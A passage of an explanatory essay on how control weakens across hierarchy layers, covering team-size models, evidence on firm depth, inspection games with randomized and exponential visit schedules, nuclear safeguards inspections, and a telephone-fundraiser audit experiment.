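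In an invented example of this effect, one idle member reduces output by twice the standard deviation of a single person's output, and chance affects each person independently. The employer sets the threshold so that when one member is idle, she punishes the team half the time. Idling is worth 1 to that member.

| Team size | Chance of punishment if everyone works | Penalty needed to deter idling | Average loss per person from undeserved punishment |
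|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 16% | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 31% | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 42% | 12.6 | 5.3 |

In the team of 100, the employer must pay each person an extra 5.3 to compensate for undeserved punishments. A different threshold would change the figures, but Rasmusen and Zenger show that the larger team is still at a disadvantage.

A large firm could try to avoid the problem by dividing itself into small teams and rewarding each for its own results. Rasmusen and Zenger reply that a unit's results usually depend on the work of other units and of management, so the firm cannot measure each unit's results separately.

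Random supervision can remove the limit here, as long as the supervisor can tell what each person did. Rauh shows how much this matters in his model, where a product fails if anything goes wrong at any stage. As the firm hires more people, each has fewer tasks and is less likely to have a problem, but more people could have one. With one choice of values in his formula, growing from 10 people to 100 raises each person's chance of success from 71 to 94 percent but lowers the chance that everyone succeeds from 1 in 30 to 1 in 300.

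In Rauh's example, a guaranteed payment of 1 would compensate a worker for her effort. Workers dislike risk, so an uncertain bonus must average more than 1. As the firm grows, average pay per worker falls from 1.41 to 1.06 if the owner can reward individual success, but rises from 30 to 300 if she can reward only the success of the whole team. Checking individuals avoids that expense, but it does not reduce the chance that the product will fail when everyone is doing their best. In Rauh's model, that risk can still limit the firm's size, as can the supply of workers.

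### Could AI agents escape these limits?

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, combine several of these limits in one model. They distinguish competence, which is how good agents are at their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their main example, the best number of workers in a firm is

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

where y is the workers' average coordination. A value of 0.75 gives a firm of 6, 0.97 gives 57 and 0.99 gives 174. At 1 or above, there is no best size and output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Competence does not appear in the formula. Doubling it doubles the firm's output but leaves the best size unchanged.

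In this model, random supervision that made everyone work twice as hard would have the same effect as doubling competence. It might also raise y somewhat, since Imas and colleagues count conflicting aims among the causes of poor coordination. But they also list limited attention, limited memory, and knowledge that people cannot fully put into words, and inspections would not change any of these.

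AI agents may not share these limits. Copies of the same AI can pass each other their complete working state and pursue the same objective. If their coordination rose above 1, a single AI firm would take over any large enough market in the model, even if the agents were only moderately good at their tasks. In a small market, demand would still limit the firm's size. Imas and colleagues present this as a scenario, not a forecast, and the evidence they cite shows that AI agents still coordinate poorly. In one set of 2025 experiments, adding agents reduced performance on planning tasks with sequential steps by 39 to 70 percent.

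## Do real organizations lose more control as they get deeper?

To test whether control loss builds up with depth, a researcher would have to measure how much of what the top intends gets done at each layer and compare hierarchies of different depths. Companies seldom record what their owners intended, and even counting layers is difficult. Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, wrote that no American company had more than ten levels around 2000, when he did his research. Ewens and Giroud, who inferred layers from job moves, found that the average company had ten from 2016 to 2023. Most of the difference probably comes from the method, since they also found that hierarchies became flatter over time. Studies that sort employees by occupation never find more than four layers, because the occupational codes allow no more.

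Firms also choose their own depth, which distorts comparisons between them. In the earlier example of Williamson's model, the best depth was three layers with a control loss of 10 percent per layer, and seven with a loss of 5 percent. The seven-layer company earns far more, yet the three-layer company would lose heavily if it grew to seven layers. Comparing the two would also understate control loss. The three-layer company gets 81 percent of the intended work and the seven-layer company 73.5 percent, which looks like a loss of only 2.4 percent per extra layer. A convincing test therefore needs a change in the number of layers that the firm did not choose.

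### Which kinds of control pass from layer to layer

William Ouchi came closest to measuring control layer by layer. In 1978 he analysed 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments of retail companies. He distinguished behaviour control, which means watching how people work, from output control, which means measuring what they produce, such as a department's sales. He found almost no consistency between layers in behaviour control, while output control passed through three layers with relatively little loss.

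Williamson's model cannot represent this difference because it uses a single share, a, for everything. If every layer kept the same share of the control above it, closely supervised managers would supervise their own staff more closely than loosely supervised managers do, whatever the value of a. Ouchi found no such pattern for behaviour control and concluded that it depends on local conditions. For example, a cleaning supervisor with three new recruits might follow them around all evening even if her own manager never visits.

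The finding also fits poorly with Calvo and Wellisz's model, in which a supervisor stops checking others if nobody checks her. Poor measurement could hide a link between layers, but the same study found one for output control.

Output control may pass through many levels with little loss because figures can be added up. A regional manager's sales are the sum of her stores' sales, so nobody has to retell them from memory, as Bartlett's participants did with stories. If a company could run entirely on such figures, a might be close to 1 and control loss would set no practical limit on its size. But sales figures omit things like how an assistant treated customers who bought nothing.

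Deep companies may depend on output measures. Data from 78 department store companies suggest that companies turn to these measures as they grow, partly because they have more layers. *Organizational Control*, a study of employees at five levels, found that measuring output and supervising behaviour do not replace each other. Managers measure output when they need legitimate evidence of performance, and they supervise behaviour when they know which actions produce the results they want. A company whose work is hard to measure may therefore stay shallow. If so, a sample of deep companies would mostly contain those that lose little control.

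Ouchi measured how similar control is from one layer to the next, not how much of the intended work gets done. Managers at every layer of a store could track sales closely while sales fell well short of the plan.

### Do deeper firms perform worse?

Canbäck compared 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million, using 1998 as his benchmark year. In a 1975 book, Williamson had described four costs of bureaucracy that grow with a firm's size, and Canbäck chose a measure for each. He then estimated how each cost affects growth and profitability, allowing for economies of scale and for the way the firm organizes its divisions.

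The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations growth or profitability changes when each cost is one standard deviation higher. Bold marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Cost of bureaucracy | Canbäck's measure | Firms with data | Growth | Profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low commitment among employees | Labour cost per employee | 146 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
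| Managers insulated from reality | Age of the company; years its officers have served | 638; 163 | **−0.61** | −0.46 |
| Weak incentives | Research spending as a share of sales | 489 | −0.06 | **−0.37** |
| Distorted communication | Number of hierarchical levels | 386 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

Firms with more levels grew slightly faster and earned slightly less, but either difference could easily be due to chance. Canbäck counts every drawback as confirmed except distorted communication, which he calls inconclusive (p = 0.212). His general conclusion that bureaucracy holds large firms back is therefore based mainly on company age, officer tenure and research spending.

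Even a clear effect would have been hard to interpret. Canbäck used the number of levels as a proxy for distorted communication, but profit could equally fall with depth because of slow decisions, private information or managers' salaries. His other measures are just as indirect. For example, an old company may grow slowly because its market is old. The weak result also doesn't show that extra layers are harmless, since the firms that lose the least control at each layer can operate with the most layers.

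Ewens and Giroud found that deeper firms earn higher profits relative to their assets and sales, but also have higher overhead costs and less revenue per employee. Control loss would reduce revenue per employee, but so would having more managers who don't make sales. Making parts in-house instead of buying them would also reduce it, because the company would need more employees for the same revenue.

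### What changes when a firm adds or removes a layer

Caliendo and colleagues followed French manufacturers over time, which removes lasting differences between firms from the comparison. When a firm added a layer, average wages in its existing layers fell by about 12 percent relative to the general trend. When a firm dropped a layer, wages in the remaining layers rose by about as much. Firms that grew without adding a layer raised wages in every layer.

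Average wages fell most near the top. In firms that went from three layers to four, they fell by 2 percent for production workers and clerks, 6 percent for supervisors and 18 percent for senior staff. The new top managers earned more than four times what the average employee had earned before. Firms barely changed the pay of people who stayed in the same layer. They lowered the average by promoting or dismissing their best-paid people and hiring less experienced ones.

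Caliendo and colleagues treat wages as a measure of knowledge. On this view, the new manager handles the rarest problems, so everyone below her can know less, as in Garicano's theory. The pattern fits Calvo and Wellisz's model less well, because in that model a new layer at the top need not change wages further down. In the earlier example, supervisors still earned 6 after the owner put managers above them. Actual wages also reflect experience, which that model leaves out, so the French data provide little evidence about whether random supervision works.

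The study's averages give a rough measure of productivity, though not of control. Relative to trend, firms that added a layer increased their hours of work by 5.5 percent and their value added (sales minus bought-in materials and services) by 4.0 percent. Value added per hour therefore fell by about 1.5 percent in these firms, while it rose by about 2.5 percent in firms that dropped a layer. Control loss would cause changes in these directions, though the examples in Williamson's model used larger losses, of 5 or 10 percent. But the new recruits' inexperience could explain the fall equally well. Firms also tend to add layers when demand is growing, and higher prices could hide part of a loss. Caliendo and colleagues stress that their results do not show cause and effect.

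Some large American firms have removed layers near the top. Rajan and Wulf (2006), in *The Flattening Firm*, studied more than 300 large firms from 1986 to 1998. Over time, more managers reported directly to the chief executive, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from division heads. However, Ewens and Giroud point out that the survey used in that study covers only the upper part of each firm. Klein (2013), in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, denies that the data show a general trend toward smaller and flatter firms.

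In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf found that American firms exposed to more competition by trade liberalization removed positions between the chief executive and the division managers. Williamson's model predicts this, because a lower price reduces the best number of layers. So does McAfee and McMillan's theory, in which long hierarchies need surplus profit to survive. The study gives good evidence that competition affects depth, but a test of control loss would have to measure how depth affects the work done.

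### Experiments on several layers at once

In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which organizations change, so the organizations' own choices cannot bias the comparison. Recent experiments have changed incentives or information at more than one layer, but not the number of layers.

*The Allocation of Incentives in Multilayered Organizations* (Deserranno, Caria and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on who should receive a bonus in 372 health units in Sierra Leone, each with one supervisor and about eight health workers who visit households. The bonus was 2,000 leones, about $0.25, for each visit a worker reported. In some units it went to the worker, in others to the supervisor, and in others each received half.

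The researchers counted visits by interviewing households, because many workers did not bother to report theirs. Households received 5.3 visits in six months without a bonus, 7.4 when either the worker or the supervisor got the whole bonus, and 8.7 when the two shared it. The total bonus per reported visit was the same whether or not it was shared, but a shared bonus added 3.4 visits, compared with 2.1 for an unshared one.

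Supervisors in these units train and advise workers and help them win the trust of their communities. They put in as much extra effort for half the bonus as for all of it, apparently because their help achieves more when workers are also trying harder. Deserranno and colleagues estimate that a supervisor's effort raises the return to a worker's effort by up to 146 percent. They add that this effect would not exist if supervisors only monitored workers, as they do in Calvo and Wellisz's model. The estimate supports Qian's assumption that managers' effort affects output directly and multiplies with the effort of the people below. But the experiment covers only two layers, so it cannot show whether a lapse by one manager would still matter five layers down.

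Supervisors who received the whole bonus could share it with their workers to encourage them, but on average they passed on less than 10 percent. Social norms discouraged such payments, and neither side could easily hold the other to a deal. Similar obstacles might make bribes harder to arrange than Tirole's model assumes. The experiment did not test this, and its frequent checks on workers' reports gave workers and supervisors little opportunity to collude.

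*Hierarchy and Performance Pay* (Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri, 2026) tested the effect of checking supervisors in a government department in Punjab, Pakistan. The department employs field staff to advise farmers, and an app records what they do. The study randomly assigned 131 sub-districts to a control group or to one of three bonus schemes. The first based bonuses on recorded activity, and the second let supervisors decide. The third also let supervisors decide, but the department's leaders received a monthly report on how each supervisor's area was doing. Two layers of management separate these supervisors from the top, so the report worked like a skip-level inspection.

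All three schemes led staff to reach more farmers. When bonuses depended on recorded activity, staff mainly made repeat visits to the same farmers. When the leaders received reports, supervisors scheduled more group trainings, covered a wider area and showed less favouritism in awarding bonuses. An earlier draft, *Incentivizing Frontline Workers and their Supervisors* (2024), reported that scheduled trainings increased by 16 percent over the control group. The difference from the other two schemes was significant only at the 10 percent level.

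This is fairly direct evidence that supervisors do their job better when someone checks them, as Calvo and Wellisz's hierarchy requires at every layer. But the reports came every month, so the experiment tested regular rather than random supervision.

An experiment in India suggests that one layer can sometimes make up for another. J-PAL's *Using Technology to Improve Direct Benefit Transfer in India* describes three layers of officials who handle wages for rural public works. Frontline officials verify the work and request payment, sub-district officials release it, and district officials oversee them. Initial processing is supposed to take eight days but took 18 on average. Dodge, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reducing Information Frictions Strengthen State Capacity?*, randomly varied which officials could use PayDash, an app that tracks pending payments.

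An earlier version of the study, *Updating the state*, reports that processing times fell by 11 percent, or about two days. Giving the app to one layer partly substituted for giving it to another, perhaps because either official could chase the same late payment. If losses multiplied as in Qian's model, improving one layer would instead make improving the next more valuable. *From Delay to PayDay*, another version of the study, warns that informing only the managers can backfire if they use their position for private gain.

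Overseers can also cause the loss. Bandiera, Best and colleagues, in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, studied 600 officials who buy supplies for the government of Punjab. Shifting authority from monitors to these officials lowered the prices they paid by 9 percent without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year, a problem that more frequent checks on the buyers would not have fixed.

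Control may depend on the number of people under each supervisor as well as the number of layers. Brahm (2026), in *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, reports an experiment that encouraged managers and workers in 12,761 small and medium-sized firms to cooperate on safety. Accidents became rarer and less severe, and the programme worked better where supervisors had few subordinates. This fits Williamson's extended model, in which control weakens as the span widens, but the firms chose their own spans.

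Of these studies, only Ouchi's compares control itself across successive layers. The company data show how depth correlates with pay, profit and competition, while the experiments show how neighbouring layers affect each other. A direct test of control loss would add a layer to some randomly chosen organizations and measure how much work gets done. If output per worker varies between firms with a standard deviation of half the average, and an extra layer lowers output by 5 percent, the test would need about 1,600 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss. For a 10 percent loss, it would need about 400 in each group, or 800 in total, which is still more than twice the 386 firms whose levels Canbäck could count.

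## How should inspections be randomized against someone trying to avoid them?

Calvo and Wellisz assume that supervisors check people at random and keep doing so even when everyone is working. A real supervisor has to decide each time whether a check is worth the effort, and the people she checks try to guess what she will decide. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

### Why both sides choose at random

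Suppose an inspector decides each evening whether to visit an office, and its cleaner decides whether to leave early. The cleaner gains 1 if she leaves early and nobody visits, and loses 9 if the inspector catches her. The inspector loses 2 by visiting, and loses 10 if the cleaner leaves early and nobody visits, because the office stays dirty. A visit prevents the loss of 10 because the inspector makes the cleaner finish the job.

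| | Cleaner stays | Cleaner leaves early |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −2, cleaner 0 | Inspector −2, cleaner −9 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, cleaner 0 | Inspector −10, cleaner +1 |

No pair of fixed choices by the inspector and the cleaner is stable. If the inspector always visited, the cleaner would always stay and the visits would be wasted. If the inspector then stopped visiting, the cleaner would start leaving early, and visits would be worthwhile again.

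The game has a stable outcome only if both sides use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the checking probability is p, the cleaner gains an average of (1 − p) × 1 − p × 9, or 1 − 10p, by leaving early. This is zero when p is 10 percent. If the cleaner leaves early with probability q, the inspector loses an average of 10q by staying away and always loses 2 by visiting. These losses are equal when q is 20 percent. At these two rates, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

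So the cleaner's gains and losses determine how often the inspector visits, and the inspector's costs determine how often the cleaner leaves early. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives general formulas with this property. If the cleaner loses 19 when caught instead of 9, the checking probability falls to 5 percent, but she still leaves early 20 percent of the time. The inspector spends half as much on visits but loses the savings to dirty offices, so her average cost stays at 2. Reducing the cost of a visit to 1 would help more, because the cleaner would then leave early only 10 percent of the time.

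### Keeping a promise to check

The inspector does much better if she can commit to a checking rule. Suppose she commits to visiting slightly more than 10 percent of the time, which is hardly more often than before. The cleaner now loses a little on average by leaving early, so she always stays. The inspector's only remaining cost is her visits, and her average cost falls from 2 to about 0.2.

The inspector no longer finds anything on her visits, so on any given evening she could save 2 by staying at home. But if the cleaner expects her to do that, the cleaner goes back to leaving early.

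The owner in Calvo and Wellisz's model needs this kind of commitment, and she has even more reason to break her word because her checks don't repair any damage. In the earlier all-or-nothing example, one check saves her a wage of 5 at most and takes up her whole week, in which she could bring in 7 by cleaning offices. If she decided afresh each week, she would never check anyone, and her subordinates would foresee this and do nothing. Unlike the owner, the supervisors she hires are checked themselves, so they have less freedom to skip their checks.

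An inspector can make such a promise believable in several ways. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds the other side can verify. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, point out that the law sometimes requires inspections, and that an inspector may keep her word because she fears people will stop making an effort if she breaks it. An inspector who deals with many people can also promise to check a fixed share of them in every period. The owner could promise to check exactly one of her five subordinates each week, chosen by lot, and they would notice if she stopped.

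An inspector may also keep checking because she learns from each check. In Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, opportunities for misconduct come and go, and the inspector learns about them only by checking. If she checks only when a check seems worthwhile in itself, violators offend just often enough to keep her indifferent between checking and not checking, as in the simple game, and her past data are worthless to her. If she also values what a check will teach her, she checks more and violators offend less. This benefit depends on her knowing more than the violators do, so it disappears if they can see the same data.

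Che and colleagues describe how New York City began using data to choose which buildings to inspect for illegally divided apartments. The share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13 percent to more than 70 percent. Inspectors had become better at finding violations, but these figures don't show whether landlords committed fewer.

### Why a recent visit should offer no safety

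An inspector who makes repeated visits also has to choose the gaps between them. If she comes every ten weeks, a cleaner she has just visited is safe from another visit for more than two months. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, reports that American nursing homes take advantage of such patterns, slackening after an inspection and improving as the next one approaches.

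Varying the gaps between inspections helps, but it can still leave visits partly predictable. If the inspector chooses each gap at random between 5 and 15 weeks, the cleaner is safe for the first 5 weeks after a visit. After 14 weeks without one, she knows that the next will come within a week.

This problem disappears if the gaps between visits follow an exponential distribution, the only continuous distribution that keeps the risk of a visit the same at every moment. The table compares three schedules that each average one visit every ten weeks.

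| Weeks since the last visit | Chance of a visit in the next week: every 10 weeks | Gaps of 5 to 15 weeks | Exponential gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 9 | 100% | 17% | 9.5% |
| 14 | – | 100% | 9.5% |

If the gaps between visits follow an exponential distribution, the cleaner cannot use the date of the last visit to predict the next one. The inspector can approximate this by drawing lots every working morning, with a 1 in 50 chance of a visit.

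The drawback is that some gaps are very long, with one in twenty lasting more than 30 weeks. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (Kantor and Roberts, 2025) describes a US federal agency that recommends repeating background checks on a random tenth of employees each year. Each employee has a 0.9^10, or 35 percent, chance of escaping every check for ten years, though the agency inferred that everyone would be covered by then. Such gaps matter if the purpose is to find people who are already a threat. They don't weaken deterrence, because someone who has escaped for ten years still faces a 10 percent chance of being checked the next year.

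Real inspectors also find it hard to be random. One security director told Kantor and Roberts about a light that was supposed to pick lanes at random for extra screening, but staff mostly took the lanes in turn. Other venues stop every tenth person, for example, and call that random. A team of three could defeat this. The first goes through and counts how often guards stop someone, and the other two swap places in the queue if necessary so that the guards don't stop the one with the weapon.

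Rossi, Prestwich and Tarim (2014), in *Statistical Constraints*, propose a way for software to search for inspection plans with chosen statistical properties. One of their tools accepts a set of numbers only if a standard test does not distinguish it from draws from an exponential distribution.

### Nuclear safeguards and a limited number of visits

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants to check that states do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations could also enrich it for bombs. At some of these plants, the agency's inspectors may enter the enrichment halls without notice, but only a limited number of times. A dishonest operator could count the visits and wait until the inspectors had used them up.

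Dresher (1962) analysed this kind of problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study of an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

A small case shows how to solve such a game. An inspector can make one visit in three months. The operator can divert material once, and he sees whether the inspector comes. He gains 1 if he succeeds and loses 1 if she catches him, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse. The solution starts with the third month and works backward.

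1. **One month left.** If the inspector still has her visit, she uses it, and the operator does nothing. If she has used it, he diverts material and gains 1.
2. **Two months left, visit unused.** Let p be the chance that she comes now. If he diverts now, he gets 1 − 2p on average. If he waits, he gains 1 next month if she comes now, and nothing if she doesn't, so he gets p. The inspector does best by making these equal, so p is 1/3 and the operator's average gain is 1/3.
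3. **Three months left.** Diverting now again gives him 1 − 2p. If he waits, he gains 1 if she comes now, and otherwise he is in the two-month game, which is worth 1/3. Waiting therefore gives him p + (1 − p)/3. These are equal when p is 1/4, and his average gain is then 1/2.

The inspector visits in the first month with a probability of 1/4, in the second with a probability of 1/4, and in the third with a probability of 1/2. If she doesn't come in the first month, she therefore comes in the second with a probability of 1/3. She favours the last month because the operator can break the rules without being caught after her visit.

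Commitment helps here too, but less than in the one-evening game. Suppose the inspector now loses 0.5 when she catches the operator, instead of gaining 1, because a diversion means her inspections failed to deter him. Under von Stengel's formulas, her average loss is 0.8 without commitment and 0.5 with it. The operator obeys the rules as long as she has a visit left, then diverts material without risk of being caught once she has used it.

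The inspector could do better still if the number of visits were not fixed. If she visits with a probability of 1/3 every month, regardless of earlier visits, she still averages one visit per quarter, but the operator's expected gain falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If she raised the probability to just over 1/2, he would have no reason to divert anything. The plant would then have to accept three visits in some quarters, and the agency would have to accept none in others. Von Stengel suggests that treaties could similarly specify an overall frequency of inspections and a public method of drawing lots.

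In his own model, the operator can steal several times, with a different reward for each theft. The last theft might be worth the most, because it completes the material for a bomb. The inspector doesn't know how much is already missing, but her best schedule depends only on the time and visits remaining and on how severe the penalty is relative to the reward. This holds only if the penalty for each attempted theft is proportional to the reward for that theft. A state one theft away from a bomb may not face a proportionally larger penalty.

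### Too few inspectors to cover everything

When inspectors are scarce, announcing where they will be can deter more violations than keeping it secret. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, gives the example of police who can each patrol one mile of road. Suppose there are 100 miles of road and five patrols, and that a driver gains 1 from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of 10 if caught. If the police keep their positions secret, the expected fine is 5 percent of 10, or 0.5 per mile, which is less than the gain, so drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow down on at least those five miles.

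In general, let Z be the miles of road, G the number of patrols, K the fine and V the gain from speeding on a mile. Announcing the positions is better than keeping them secret if

K × G/Z < V < K

With more than ten patrols in the example, secrecy would stop all speeding and would be the better choice.

The police can also combine the two approaches by announcing a stretch of just under 50 miles but not where on it the five patrols will be. The risk of being caught there is then slightly over 10 percent, so drivers obey the limit on all of it. Lazear notes that the California Highway Patrol did something like this on a holiday weekend in 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one motorway. The cleaning company's owner, whose 50 checks were too few to deter 3,125 cleaners from shirking, could likewise announce that all her checks would fall on a particular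 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 cleaners would then do their work.

When a tax authority has few auditors, announcing which deductions they will examine deters more cheating, but keeping this secret brings in more money, because people cheat on everything and some of them pay fines. Traffic police mostly don't face this conflict. For exams, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning hard, because they might otherwise study nothing.

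Concentrating checks makes sense when harm adds up across violations, as with speeding, where any reduction is an improvement. It makes less sense when a single violation can do most of the damage, as with plutonium theft, because a thief who learns which doors have no guard can use one of them.

### Checking to deter and checking to learn

An inspector may want to learn how things stand as well as deter misconduct. Varas and colleagues show that random visits are the cheapest way to deter misconduct, while regular reviews are better for learning.

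In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low, and its income depends on its reputation. Effort makes high quality more likely, and an inspection makes the true quality public. Quality can change again before the inspector comes, so a later inspection motivates the firm less. An inspection T years away has e^(−(r+λ)T) times the effect of an immediate one, where r is the interest rate and λ is the rate at which quality can change.

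Suppose r + λ is 1 and effort is worthwhile for the firm only if this factor averages at least one half. With regular inspections, the incentive is weakest just after a visit, when the next one is furthest away, so the gap can be at most 0.69 years. That requires at least 1.44 inspections a year. Later in each cycle, the incentive is stronger than it needs to be, so some of the inspector's work is wasted. If the gaps are exponentially distributed, with an average of m visits a year, the factor averages m/(m + 1) at all times, so an average of one visit a year is enough.

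Random visits are less useful for learning, because some come soon after the previous one, when the inspector already knows the answer. If she wants the information for its own sake, for example to steer pupils towards good schools, she may do best to start by giving each firm a "holiday" without inspections. When it ends, she inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest on a list for random visits.

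With the same numbers and a holiday of 0.4 years, she would inspect 49 percent of firms as soon as it ended and visit the rest at random, at an average rate of one visit a year. That takes about 1.1 inspections per firm a year, slightly more than purely random visits but well below the 1.44 of a regular schedule. The best length for the holiday depends on how much she values the information. If inspections are cheap enough, she wants information so often that regular reviews also provide all the deterrence she needs. Varas and colleagues leave out fines, and they expect other incentives of this kind to favour regular reviews.

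### When an inspection can uncover old misconduct

A firm in that model can slack for a while and still have high quality when the inspector arrives. But when misconduct leaves permanent traces, such as money missing from the accounts, random timing is not necessarily better, and the best schedule depends on whether hard work shortens or prolongs a project.

Suppose a sponsor funds a project and cancels it if an inspection finds that its manager has ever been idle. Without inspections, the manager would get twice as much from the project by idling throughout as by working throughout. She then has no reason to idle until the first inspection if the project, with her idling, has at least an even chance of still running when the inspector comes. Projects also end for unrelated reasons, at a rate of one a year. In the first row of the table, work produces a breakthrough at a rate of one a year,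 which ends the project. In the last row, idleness causes a disaster at the same rate.

| Effect of work | Fixed gap needed | Inspections per project | Average random gap needed | Inspections per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings a breakthrough | 8.3 months | **0.33** | 12 months | 0.50 |
| Does not affect the project's length | 8.3 months | 1.00 | 12 months | 1.00 |
| Prevents a disaster | 4.2 months | 2.41 | 6 months | **2.00** |

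Fixed inspection dates are cheaper for research because a researcher who works hard will often make her discovery before the date, so the sponsor doesn't have to pay for the inspection. An idle researcher is more likely to face it. A guard at a power station needs some early inspections, because if she neglects her job, an accident may happen before a fixed inspection could catch her. But if every inspection came early, she would relax afterwards. Exponentially distributed gaps between inspections solve this problem by keeping the chance of an inspection constant. Economic theorists have proved that no timing is cheaper than fixed dates for the researcher or exponential gaps for the guard.

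The result changes if idleness only sometimes leaves evidence. A second inspection soon after the first is then unlikely to find anything new, so spacing visits out works better, and regular inspections can be best even for a guard whose work prevents only a few disasters. Random timing becomes the better choice again if people can remove the evidence by working hard just before a visit, as students do when they cram for an exam. The Las Vegas restaurants did this when they fixed violations while the inspector was next door.

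## How much does behavior change when the chance of an audit changes?

An inspector who draws lots every morning to decide whom to check controls the probability of a check exactly. But that probability can only deter people who have some idea how high it is and who mind being caught. Field experiments can test both conditions by changing the probability for some people but not for others. They need to measure misconduct separately from the inspections they vary, because an employer who halves the number of inspections can find fewer violations even if people commit more.

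### Invented pledges at a telephone fundraiser

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analysed an experiment that solved this problem. In 1994 an American company that raised money for charities by telephone wanted to know how little checking it needed. Its callers, who worked at 16 sites, earned a bonus if they collected enough pledges. The company paid the bonus before the donations arrived, so callers could earn more by inventing pledges. To discourage this, head office phoned some donors within hours and deducted failed pledges from the caller's total. Each check cost as much as the original call.

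Callers knew that head office made checks but not how many, so they had to infer the rate from the failed pledges reported to them at the end of each week. At four sites, the company raised the true rate from 10 to 25 percent to measure cheating precisely, but it passed on only some of the results. To the callers and their supervisors, who did not know about the experiment, the rate looked like 0, 2, 5 or 10 percent. After eight weeks, the company changed the visible rate at three of these sites. At the other 12 sites, it cut the true rate from 10 to 5 percent.

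Some donors change their minds, so Nagin and colleagues concentrated on suspicious pledges, where the phone number was disconnected or the person denied having promised anything. There were about two of these for every 100 pledges that donors confirmed. The table shows how many more suspicious pledges there were at each visible rate than at 25 percent, the rate the company had used a year earlier.

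| Visible audit rate | Extra suspicious pledges per 100 confirmed, four experimental sites | Same, all 16 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0% | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Callers cheated most when checks seemed to have stopped altogether. The experimental sites show no clear trend in cheating at audit rates between 10 and 2 percent. Across all 16 sites, the increase in cheating at a 5 percent audit rate is statistically solid, but it comes mostly from the 12 sites whose audit rates fell at the same time. Anything else that changed that summer could therefore have contributed.

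### Working out the rate from experience

Nagin and colleagues explain the jump at zero with a rough calculation. Suppose a caller collects 120 genuine pledges a week and invents four, and head office would wrongly classify 8 percent of the genuine ones as suspicious. If it checks 10 percent of pledges, she has a 25 percent chance of hearing about no suspicious pledges that week. One such week is not unusual, but if three such callers compare notes, there is only a 1.6 percent chance that they all had one.

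Under the same assumptions, smaller cuts are harder to notice. With a rate of 5 percent, the caller would have a clean week half the time, and with 2 percent, three quarters of the time. She would need many weeks to tell either rate from 10 percent on her own. The assumed error rate of 8 percent also looks high, since donors disowned only about two pledges per 100. If the error rate were 2 percent, she would have a clean week half the time even under the old rate, and the three callers would need two clean weeks each to be confident that something had changed.

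Another explanation is that people tend to exaggerate small risks but recognize when there is no risk, so they may treat a 2 percent rate much like a 10 percent rate. If either explanation is right, an employer who quietly reduces checks may keep most of the deterrence for a while, as long as it doesn't stop checking. But the experiment lasted only 14 weeks, and callers might eventually have learned to recognize a 2 percent rate.

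If employees have to learn the checking probability in this way, a new supervisor may get little effort at first even if she checks as often as Calvo and Wellisz's model requires, and a supervisor who has stopped checking may get full effort until her employees find out.

### Who cheated and who did not

At the site with no visible checks, 16 of the 39 callers surveyed had more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. At all four sites, the typical caller had almost no suspicious pledges in any week, while the worst 5 percent had several.

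Callers cheated more after getting away with it. For every suspicious pledge that head office found but did not report in the first week, a caller had 1.3 more in the second. Some of this is habit, since people who cheat one week are likely to cheat the next. To exclude habit, Nagin and colleagues used only the differences that the visible audit rates created. By this method, each unreported pledge led to 0.7 or 0.8 more the following week over the whole experiment.

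A survey just before the experiment asked callers whether the company cared about them, whether it took advantage of them, and whether it was a good place to work. Among callers with a favourable view, each unreported pledge in the first week was associated with 0.9 more in the second, compared with 1.6 among the rest. Callers who disliked the company may have cared less about losing the job or felt less guilty about cheating it.

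Callers who expected difficulty finding an equally good job responded more strongly to getting away with cheating, with 1.3 more suspicious pledges compared with 0.7 for callers who expected to find another job easily. This contradicts the deterrence condition, in which people with more to lose need less checking. Nagin and colleagues suggest that some callers had poor job prospects because they had trouble controlling their impulses, but they call this speculative. The company also paid about what callers could earn elsewhere, so few of them had much to lose.

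The deductions alone could not have deterred anybody who thought only about money. A caller who invents a pledge keeps the extra pay if nobody checks and merely loses it again if somebody does, so cheating pays at any audit rate below 100 percent. Cutting the rate from 10 percent to zero raises her expected gain by only a ninth. A purely self-interested caller would have held back only because too many suspicious pledges could eventually get her fired, and that threat disappears when head office reports nothing. Other callers were presumably honest whatever the rate.

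### When someone else has already reported the facts

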